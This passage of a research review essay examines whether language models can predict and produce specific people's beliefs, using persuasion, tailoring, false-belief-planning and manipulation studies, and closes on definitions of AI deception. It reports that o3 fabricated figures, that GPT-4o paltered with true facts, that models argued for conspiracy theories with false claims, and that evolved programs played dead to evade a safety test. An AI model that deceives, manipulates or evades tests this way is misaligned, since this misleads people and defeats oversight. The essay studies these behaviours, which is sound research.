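A forecaster who could tell in advance whose beliefs will move would do better than one who predicted a moderate shift for everyone, but there is little evidence that models can do this. Pohl and colleagues had six models rank the three comments by how convincing each participant would find them. The average rank correlation with the participant's own ranking was between −0.04 and 0.02.

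### Human forecasters and newer models

People may find these forecasts just as hard. Rescala and colleagues asked crowdworkers to predict voters' views after a debate, given a description of each voter. The crowdworkers were right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would be right 33.3% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-4 was at least comparable to the crowdworkers, who were not much better than chance. Shen and colleagues did not test human forecasters, so there is no human score to compare with the correlations of 0.38 to 0.46.

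The PUPPET forecasts come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and Rescala and colleagues and Freeborn and colleagues used models at least as old, so these results can't establish what frontier models could do in late 2026. The newer evidence is mixed. GPT-5.5 was the best of the eight models on ChangeMyView but was wrong about 41% of the time. In Pohl and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest average error of the six models, at 0.64 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5.2 had an average error of 0.73, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3-32B (0.74). None of these studies tested GPT-6.

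### From belief shift to wrong inference

A model that correctly predicted that Ruth's credence would rise by 0.20 and Omar's by 0.50 would have predicted how far the seller's sentence misleads each of them, because the sentence is true and the claim they come to believe more strongly is false. In most studies of belief shift, neither condition holds.

One PUPPET statement was "Companies generally act in users' best interests". People can reasonably dispute this, so a participant who moved towards it didn't necessarily form a false belief. Shen and colleagues also didn't require GPT-4o's messages to be true, so some shifts may only reflect how much a participant trusted the model.

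| Requirement | PUPPET | ChangeMyView pairs | Bayesian networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| The inferred claim is false | Mostly matters of opinion | Only 28% of posts make factual claims | Mostly matters of opinion |
| The tester measures the reader's belief | Yes | Yes, through the poster's delta | Yes |
| Readers differ, and their descriptions give a clue | Yes, mainly the first rating | Only through the post itself | Yes, through related beliefs |
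| The tester compares forecasts with simple baselines | No | Only chance | Yes, another person with similar beliefs |

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to factual belief. It used data from 341 people who had rated true or false statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and then been able to revise their own. Twelve open-weight models role-played these participants from short profiles. The models' changes correlated only weakly with the real ones. People's changes correlated at about 0.33 with how far their first ratings were from the group's average. The same correlation averaged 0.47 for the six models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so those models followed the group more closely than people did.

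Even so, the participants learned only what other people thought and got no new facts about immigration or oil. A forecaster therefore had to predict how far they would conform, rather than what they would infer from a true sentence.

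## Choosing what to reveal or do to produce a belief

A seller who wants Omar to overrate her medicine can pick a sentence that will make him do so without writing down a forecast of his credence. Some researchers test models similarly, by giving them a belief or choice to bring about in someone else and recording whether the models succeed.

These tests are meant to measure planning theory of mind, which the psychologists Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman described in 2022. It is the ability to use a model of someone's mind to choose words or actions that will change what they believe or do. To answer a question about where Sally will look for her marble, one only has to recall where she last saw it, but to make her look in the wrong place, one has to work backwards from the false belief to events that would cause it, such as moving the marble while she is out. A model might predict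 correctly where Sally will look and still fail to plan how to mislead her. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this failure to correctly predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors.

This kind of planning includes predicting how each possible sentence would affect the listener, but a model can also succeed by luck or with an argument that works on nearly everyone.

### A game of selective disclosure

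*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game called MindGames. A persuader has eight short messages to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target doesn't know four of them.

Here is a simplified game about AI policy, one of the themes in the study. The target likes safety, development speed and public trust equally, so a proposal's value to the target is the sum of its effects on all three. Asterisks mark the four facts the target doesn't know.

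| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Value on the five known facts | Value after two more facts | Value on all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the persuader's choice) | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader reveals only that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B.

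Winning therefore means using true statements to steer the target to a choice they would reject if they knew all the facts. The target ends up falsely believing that A is the best of the three, so this game is unusually close to a test of wrong inferences. The target isn't necessarily worse off than before, though. In this example, the target values A more than C and loses only in comparison with B.

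In the original version, the target is a simple bot that always chooses the proposal with the highest value given the facts it has. It assigns unknown effects a value of zero and infers nothing from the persuader's failure to mention B. Its mistake comes purely from omission, unlike Omar's, which came from an implicature. A suspicious person might be harder to mislead in this way.

Persuaders who reveal facts at random rarely win. Of the nine facts, two are necessary and two others would spoil the plan. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

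(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts, and the bracketed term is the chance of then including both necessary ones. Their product is highest when n is 6, at 7.5%.

### Whether persuaders could lie

According to Moore and colleagues, the 2025 game prevented persuaders from giving the bot false information. Persuaders could still embellish. In one later game, OpenAI's o3 model told the bot that A's effect on safety was a "10-point swing" and its other effects were worth about 3 points each. These sizes were not part of the game, and the bot's choice did not depend on them.

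Later experiments with human targets seem to have had no such restriction. In one conversation about ocean energy, o3 said a proposal would spend 2% of its revenue on restoring kelp beds and coral. In another, about school lunches, it said a larger menu would cause 15–20% food waste. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower things such as the health of marine ecosystems or the school's budget, so o3 made up these details. Only the games with the bot come close to testing persuasion with true statements alone.

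### Success with a bot and with people

In the 2025 study, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, persuaded the bot in 78% of games when it could see what the bot knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did 11 percentage points worse than people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues repeated the test with o3 and added two experiments with human targets. The table shows how often each persuader got the target to choose the persuader's proposal.

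| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind shown | People, target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot with a hidden mind, o3 did about as well as a persuader revealing facts at random. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. In one game, o3 began by praising A for increasing development speed and public trust. It didn't ask what the bot valued until its fourth message, and then learned that the bot disliked both.

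In the second experiment, the researchers told human targets which outcomes to like or dislike and paid them for choosing accordingly. They had to discard 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. When the target's mind was hidden, o3 outperformed human persuaders (51% versus 34%), but this lead could be due to chance because each figure comes from fewer than 50 games. Its lead when the target's mind was shown was statistically reliable.

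The third experiment used targets' real preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. It measured which proposal the target chose, not how strongly the target believed any claim, though the researchers describe it as measuring changes in real beliefs. The 94% is 17 of the 18 games that remained after the researchers discarded 78% of o3's games in that condition. When they restored the games excluded because of the target's first choice, o3 no longer did reliably better with the target's mind shown than with it hidden.

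### How people came to agree

The researchers also calculated what the bot would have chosen after reading each conversation with a human target. In the second experiment's hidden-mind games, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of the successful persuaders must therefore have relied on something other than revealing the right facts.

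Politeness is one possible explanation. When two proposals are equally good on the known facts, the bot keeps its original preference, while a person may go along with the persuader because they lose nothing by doing so. Human targets also volunteered what they wanted, so persuaders had less need to ask. And o3 sometimes tried to change what a target valued, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

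The targets were rarely worse off for agreeing. In the second experiment, they chose what the bot would have chosen in 61% of games, an equally good option in another 20%, and an option that was better for them in the remaining 19%. The success rates with human targets therefore don't measure how often targets made a wrong inference. Someone who moves from C to A for a sensible reason counts as persuaded, even if she never comes to believe that A is better than B.

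Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have persuaded people by flooding them with information, but their data give this little support. In the second experiment, o3 kept its advantage after they controlled for message length and the number of different facts revealed. Longer messages were associated with less success, and revealing more facts made no reliable difference. However, o3's messages were almost three times as long as people's, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of whether o3 or a person was writing.

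### Whether persuasion and modelling the target are separate

From these results, Moore and colleagues conclude that a persuader can succeed without planning around the target's mental states (planning theory of mind). They also suggest that o3 cannot do such planning. In their account, people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive strategies.

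The evidence for the first claim is good. In the second experiment, human persuaders won about a third of the hidden-mind games with human targets, using conversations that would almost never have persuaded the bot. Yet people in the first experiment persuaded the bot in 29% of games. People may well be able to plan around a target's mind, but apparently they don't bother when something easier works. Success with human targets is therefore weak evidence that a persuader has this ability.

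The second claim rests mainly on o3's 6% with the bot, for which the researchers acknowledge several other explanations.

One weakness is planning over several steps. When the target's mind is hidden, the persuader must ask questions and remember the answers before choosing which facts to reveal. The 2025 study tried different instructions for o1-preview, with 20 games per version. A hint that it might want to ask questions didn't help. Showing it a perfectly played game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%, and making it choose each move from a menu of questions and disclosures raised the rate to 80%. So o1-preview could use information about the target, but usually didn't collect it in ordinary conversation. Nobody reports trying the menu with o3.

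The bot answers questions but never volunteers information, unlike the speakers in most conversations in a model's training data. This may well have hurt o3's performance. But people are also used to cooperative partners, and they adapted by asking more questions.

**Errors in the classifier.** GPT-4o judged whether each message revealed a fact or asked a question. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that a person had marked as revealing something and 3 of the 17 marked as asking something. These error rates are high, but o3 won 65% of games with the mind shown despite the same classifier, so the errors can't explain most of the drop to 6%. They might explain part of o1-preview's improvement with the menu, which didn't use the classifier.

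The menu result is the strongest reason to think these models may be able to plan around a target's mind. Moore and colleagues could reply that knowing what to ask is part of understanding other people. That seems right for a persuader who meets a stranger, but it matters less for reader-specific prediction, because the tester gives the model a description of the reader.

The version that shows the target's mind is therefore the closer comparison, and in that version o3 did about three times as well as people. But the target there is a fully described bot that follows a fixed rule, so finding the right two facts takes only addition and some trial and error. The 65% shows that o3 could often find true statements that would mislead such a target, but not whether it could work out what an accountant who follows the news would assume about a medical trial.

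### A newer model in a simpler game

o3 dates from April 2025, and there seems to be no published run of MindGames with a later model. The nearest newer evidence is a game of hide-and-seek in Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*. Two players repeatedly choose between two actions. The seeker wins a round by matching the hider, and the hider wins by choosing differently. The opponent is a program that forms beliefs about what the other player will do next, so the researchers know exactly what it believes at every step.

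When its only information about the opponent was the record of earlier rounds, GPT-5.4 estimated the opponent's beliefs with a mean squared error of 0.027, higher than the 0.013 that always guessing 0.5 would have given. In a separate test of 54 decisions, telling GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs raised how often it made the best choice from 67% to 96%.

This resembles the gap between o3's results when minds were hidden and when they were shown, even though hide-and-seek has no conversation or classifier and doesn't require players to think of questions. The similarity suggests that these models do have difficulty inferring beliefs, and that the gap is not only a side effect of how MindGames works. But players in hide-and-seek infer beliefs from a series of moves, and a model might do better with a written description of a person. Xie and colleagues also did not test GPT-6.

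### Producing beliefs without words

A person can also create a false belief by controlling what someone sees. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Ben Slater and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using a set of tasks called NCP-ExploreToM. The model receives a list of goals and has to achieve them by moving characters and objects between rooms. For example, the laptop may have to end up in reception and Olivia in the cafeteria, with Olivia believing that the laptop is in the break room. One solution is to let Olivia see the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

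The test has 600 tasks, of which 160 involve only true beliefs and 440 include at least one false belief. Forty people each did 15 tasks in a visual drag-and-drop version. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same goals had already been met. They passed a story only if they answered every question about it correctly. Some of the rates below are calculated from the differences and variances in the paper.

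| | Produced the true beliefs | Produced the false beliefs | Answered questions on the false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 55% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | under 1% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, GPT-5 was the only model that did better than people at producing false beliefs. Every model, like the human group, was better at producing true beliefs than false ones. The research company Prolific, where one of the co-authors works, calls this difference "a modest piece of reassurance" in its summary of the paper.

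How reassuring this gap is depends on its cause. To produce a true belief, the model often only needs the character to be present when something happens. A false belief usually takes more moves, because the model has to show the character one thing, send them away and then change it. Longer tasks are harder in general, and GPT-5's success rate fell to around 60% on extra tasks that combined four or five beliefs. Slater and colleagues did not compare true-belief and false-belief tasks with the same number of moves, so the average gap could be partly due to false-belief tasks being longer.

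Length can't fully explain the two Haiku models' results. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed at least 17 of the 40 true-belief tasks that combined three beliefs, even if all its failures on true-belief tasks were among those 40. But it completed none of the 80 tasks that required a single false belief, some of which need only a few moves. It also failed nearly all the question versions, so it seems to have been unable to track false beliefs at all.

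Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually tell what a character falsely believed but often failed to plan the moves that would produce that belief. They answered the questions correctly in more than 80% of false-belief tasks but produced the beliefs in fewer than half. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering and acting, and its scores for true and false beliefs differed by only 8 points, compared with 34 for people. If newer models plan even better, these gaps may offer little reassurance.

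Models have more trouble when they must also control a body. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had small open models guide or mislead another agent through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Most of the models could not even send consistent signals.

### Turning persuasion into a test of prediction

| Requirement | MindGames with the bot | MindGames with people | NCP-ExploreToM |
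|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Yes, apart from embellishments that the bot ignores | Not enforced | There is no statement |
| The inferred claim is false | Yes, that the persuader's proposal is best | Not always, since people can agree for other reasons | Yes, in 440 of the 600 tasks |
| The tester measures the reader's belief | A program calculates the choice | Only the final choice | A program calculates the beliefs |
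| Readers differ, and their descriptions give a clue | Yes, if the persuader can see the target's mind | Yes, if the persuader can see the target's mind | Only in what they have seen |
| The tester compares the score with simple baselines | Yes, random disclosure | Yes, random disclosure | Only with people |

None of these tests requires the model to make a forecast, so a success doesn't show whether the model expected it. NCP-ExploreToM also resembles the seller's sentence less than MindGames does, because its characters believe only what they have seen and never draw conclusions from what someone tells them.

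A few changes would make MindGames with human targets a direct test of reader-specific prediction. The model could choose from a list of the nine facts instead of writing freely, which would rule out falsehoods and rhetoric. Before sending each message, it would forecast the target's credence that A is the best proposal for them, and the target would report that credence after reading. The tester could then compare the model's error with that of the averaging baseline. The tester could also ask for forecasts about messages the model did not send, and show those messages to similar targets. This would reveal whether the model chose its message for the effect it expected or would have sent the same one to anybody.

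## Persuasion tailored to the recipient

Tailoring means changing a message to fit what the sender knows about its recipient. If a tailored message changes the recipient's belief more than a strong message written for everybody, the persuader may have predicted something about that person. Many researchers have made this comparison with language models because advertisers and political campaigns already practise tailoring. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, list tailoring and theory of mind as separate reasons why language models might be persuasive, but a gain from tailoring could be a sign of both.

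### From a good prediction to a more persuasive message

The reasoning behind these experiments is roughly as follows:

1. From a description of a reader, the model can predict how much each possible message would move that reader.
2. Readers differ in which message moves them most.
3. The description gives some clue to that difference.
4. The model uses its predictions to choose what to write.
5. So the model will persuade people more when it has their descriptions than when it writes one strong message for everybody.

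If an experiment finds no gain, any of the first four premises could be at fault. Suppose the seller has a second true sentence, that the medicine has been on sale abroad for ten years, and that the two sentences would raise the buyers' credence in the 1% rate by these amounts:

| Reader | Sentence about the trial | Sentence about sales abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Omar | 0.50 | 0.10 |

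If both buyers get the same sentence, the one about the trial works best, with an average shift of 0.35. Giving each buyer the sentence that works best on them raises the average to 0.40, so perfect knowledge of both buyers adds only 0.05. If the sentence about sales abroad moved Ruth by 0.10 instead of 0.30, that knowledge would add nothing, because the trial sentence would be best for both.

Tailoring can also make the seller less persuasive if the predictions are poor. If the seller picks the right sentence for each buyer with probability p, the average shift is 0.15 + 0.25p, which exceeds the 0.35 achieved without tailoring only if p is more than 0.8. A seller who is right 70% of the time would therefore do better not to tailor, despite knowing something about the buyers.

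The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on the comparison. If each buyer gets the other's best sentence, the average shift is only 0.15. An experiment that compared matched with mismatched messages would therefore find a difference of 0.25, five times the gain over the best generic message, even though the seller's knowledge is the same in both cases.

### Advertisements matched to personality

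Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran experiments with 1,788 participants. In most of them, an early ChatGPT model wrote messages for opposite kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated the messages and took a personality test. People tended to prefer the messages that matched their own traits or values, and 20 of the 33 effects the researchers tested were statistically reliable.

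Most of these experiments compared matched messages with mismatched ones, but the last compared matched messages with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and picked the trait on which each person was furthest from average. GPT-3.5 wrote each person an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers. Among the first adverts people saw, the tailored ones for Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the generic ones, and people were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For the trainers, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

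The generic advert was not a strong comparison. The researchers asked only for "a short ad" and got a list of sights and restaurants. The advert for disorganised people had a more distinctive theme, a weekend without schedules or plans. That theme might appeal to organised people as well, but we can't tell, because nobody in this experiment saw an advert written for the opposite personality.

Matz and colleagues originally planned to describe each person's whole personality, but they dropped this because ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait in turn, rather than a message suited to someone who is, for example, both curious and shy. It seems to have matched phrases to trait labels without accounting for how the traits combine in a person, although newer models may do better.

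*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes a similar matching effect with ten real political adverts from Facebook, which 1,244 people rated in two studies. But in both cases participants mainly judged the messages, and someone can find an advert persuasive without changing any belief about the product or the party.

### Political messages with right and wrong profiles

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured people's views instead. Its 8,587 US participants gave details such as age, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on one of four political issues, while a control group read nothing. Some messages were generic, and others used between one and nine of the participant's details or the same number of incorrect ones.

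| Message | Average increase in support, compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.2 points |
| Tailored to the correct details | 4.8 points |
| Tailored to incorrect details | 3.1 points |

One would expect this order from a seller who is right about the buyers 70% of the time. However, only the difference between the generic message and the one with incorrect details was statistically reliable across all four issues.

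The group with incorrect details is the most useful part of the design because GPT-4 had the same instructions for both tailored groups, so any difference between them must come from whether the details were true. On support for NATO, the difference was clear, with an effect of 5.6 points for correct details and 1.0 for incorrect ones. GPT-4 had therefore adapted its messages in ways that mattered to readers, though its generic message still did better, at 8.4 points. The adaptation could have been quite crude, since a message written for a conservative may put off a liberal, and a stereotype of each is enough to produce that effect.

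Each extra detail added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not reliably different from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may be the same for everyone, which would make the second premise false. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or treated every member of a group as holding its most common view. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

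Teeny and Matz objected that such a result doesn't show that tailoring by AI cannot work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed, noting that they had tested only one model with one style of prompt.

### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for a gain from tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

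The researchers measured how much participants agreed with their opponent's side after the debate, taking their earlier views into account. The baseline was a debate between two people who did not have these details.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with details | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without details | +22% | −16% to +77% |
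| Person with details | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The details raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.81 divided by 1.22). If they made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from predicting individuals. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to use the details "astutely" to persuade its opponent, which could have changed how it argued even if the details were uninformative. The study had no group in which GPT-4 received incorrect details, which would have shown which explanation was right. They found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the details, but style is a poor guide to which arguments it chose.

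The generic version was again at a disadvantage because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence. Choosing the right reason for the listener may matter more when a model can't give many.

### A test with 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They tried three ways of using information about a participant:

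- putting the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, in the model's instructions
- fine-tuning models on earlier conversations, about half of which included this information and nine further details, such as age, ideology and trust in AI
- giving the same information to a reward model, a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the person's view, so that the chatbot could send the best one

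On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the change in people's views (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The average conversation changed people's views by about 9.4 points.

The amount of information in a conversation mattered much more. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompting strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points, so the whole gain from tailoring was equal to the gain associated with one or two extra claims. A persuader can add claims without knowing anything about the listener, which fits the result that o3 could persuade people in MindGames without finding out what they knew or valued.

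The extra claims were less often true. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when its instructions emphasised information and 78% otherwise. But the persuasion does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

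In the conversations without tailoring, the model could still read what the participant wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation, and the same is true of the debates with GPT-4. A model might learn a good deal about Omar from his replies and gain little more from knowing his age.

### A meta-analysis and a trial with heart-rate data

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (a standardised difference of 0.02), but the results varied a great deal between studies. The meta-analysis provides very little evidence about tailoring, because it compared models with human persuaders rather than with generic messages, and only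 one of the 12 estimates, from the debates with GPT-4, involved a tailored model.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, a small trial by Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), 24 people talked to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset while it argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had this data. They shifted towards its position in 53% of the conversations with the data, compared with 26% of those without it.

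The model with the heart-rate data also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, while the other version had neither the data nor the instructions. The model with the data asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could have made it more persuasive even if the data didn't help. Giving it another participant's heart-rate data, with the same instructions, would show whether the person's own data made a difference.

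### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared and measured different things. The effect of tailoring is clearest when matched adverts are compared with mismatched ones, which is also the comparison that gives the largest difference in the example of Ruth and Omar. Tailoring adds little or nothing when the generic message was generated by a model to be as persuasive as possible and the outcome is a political view. The topic may also matter, since an advert can present a weekend in Rome as several different kinds of holiday, while there may be only a few good arguments for a policy.

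Thin profiles are another likely reason. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that predicted how easily a chatbot could persuade people. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political affiliation, age and race, which are common in profiles, made no reliable difference. Profiles of this kind also barely helped models predict how much people's beliefs would change in PUPPET.

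But thin profiles can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's own reasons for their view and still found only a small gain. Those reasons may sometimes include an assumption like Omar's belief about the trial's size, but people often don't state, or even notice, the assumptions that mislead them.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If tailoring made messages five points more effective for half of the readers and five points less effective for the rest, the average gain would be zero. Hackenburg and Margetts did find that their tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people. Tailoring may therefore affect some readers even when the average gain is zero. But this possibility does little to defend the model's predictions, because a model that could predict which readers would respond worse to tailoring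 would have sent them the generic message.

### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

Most of these experiments were about products or policies, where there is often no false belief to measure. Costello and colleagues instead tested whether chatbots could make people believe conspiracy theories. Each of their 3,996 US participants named a theory they were unsure about and explained their view. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Another model fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false.

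| Model | Change in belief when the model had instructions to argue for the theory (0–100 scale) | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
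| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every row except the third. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief in them fell.

The third row comes closest to testing wrong inferences. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, restricting it to accurate claims cut its effect by about two-thirds, while its arguments against them stayed about as effective. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which it did not really argue for the theory, often because the facts led it to argue the other way. In the rest, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Costello and colleagues call its method in these conversations paltering, because it chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would explain them.

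The few false claims that remained may not explain the rise in belief. In the three GPT-4o experiments, belief also rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random within each experiment, so these conversations may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that mostly true statements can lead people towards a false belief.

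The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o predicted how the person it was talking to would respond. Every conversation began with the participant's own account of the theory, so there is no untailored version for comparison. The model may have tailored its facts to each person's doubts or used facts that sound suspicious to almost anybody. About half of the participants chose one of 18 recurring topics, such as the Kennedy assassination. Researchers could therefore give the model another person's account of the same theory and see whether it persuades people less.

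### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) from how often it changes what they think or do (efficacy). The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements.

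One version of the model was instructed to promote a hidden goal using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second version had the same kind of goal but wasn't instructed to use these tactics, and was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and could act on them, for example by donating part of their payment.

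In the policy conversations, where the researchers measured propensity, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions were about equally effective in these conversations, and both usually did better than the cards. Outside the policy conversations, the explicit instructions helped on some measures, including changing people's preferred supplement.

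People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. The appeals may have backfired, or the model may have resorted to them when people were already resisting. Asking the model before each appeal to predict whether the person will resist would help separate these explanations.

Neither propensity nor efficacy measures whether a model could predict who would be persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised manipulation to future work, but they found that participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of the materials also differed by country, but responses clearly varied between audiences, and a model could have tried to predict that variation.

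### When a tailoring gain is evidence of prediction

If tailoring makes messages more persuasive, and the gain disappears when readers swap profiles, that is good evidence that the model predicted something about its readers. A message written for Omar should work better on Omar than one written for Ruth does, and the reverse should hold for Ruth. If the message written for Omar works better on both of them, it is probably just a better message.

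By this standard, the personality experiments are evidence that even an early ChatGPT model could predict what broad types of people would like. The NATO result is weaker evidence of the same ability, because the effect appeared on only one of the four issues. The gains in the debates and in the study of 76,977 people may come from predictions about readers, but neither experiment included swapped profiles. A model that can't predict any differences between readers could have produced the conspiracy and manipulation results, and it could also get a high average effect from a generic message.

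None of these experiments is a direct test of predicting wrong inferences:

| Requirement | Personality adverts | Political tailoring | Conspiracies, accurate claims only | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Not checked | Not required | Mostly | Not required in one version |
| The inferred claim is false | No, the outcome is a preference | Mostly matters of opinion | Usually | Mostly preferences and opinions |
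| The tester measures the reader's belief | No, ratings and willingness to pay | Yes, as agreement with a position | Yes | Yes, as a view or preference |
| Readers differ, and their descriptions give a clue | Yes, usually one trait | Yes | Yes, through their own accounts | Only through the conversation |
| The tester compares forecasts with simple baselines | No forecasts | No | No forecasts | No forecasts |

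Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model comes closest to meeting the last requirement because it forecast how people's views would change. They used its forecasts to choose replies, which made the open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. A tester could score forecasts made with and without the personal details against each participant's final rating, and compare both with the average change for that issue. This would measure how much the details improve the forecasts, even where one reply is best for everybody and tailoring can't make the chatbot more persuasive.

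## Whether deceiving someone requires predicting what they will infer

Models in the persuasion experiments often changed people's beliefs, but the researchers rarely checked whether the models could predict those changes. Deception might require more foresight than persuasion, because a deceiver aims to produce a false belief and so needs some idea of how to do it, but this depends partly on what counts as deception.

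### Definitions of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The definition is meant to apply whether or not AI systems literally have beliefs and goals. In one of their examples, a safety test removed programs that copied themselves too fast, and the programs came to play dead during the test. Selection alone can explain this, because variants that happened to stay still survived without having to predict what a tester would conclude.

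Other researchers hold that deception must be intentional. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues adapted to AI systems a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate it with a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong in 90% of games and weak in the rest, and only the signaller knows which. The target sees whether the signaller defends or retreats before deciding whether to attack. The target does best by attacking only weak signallers.

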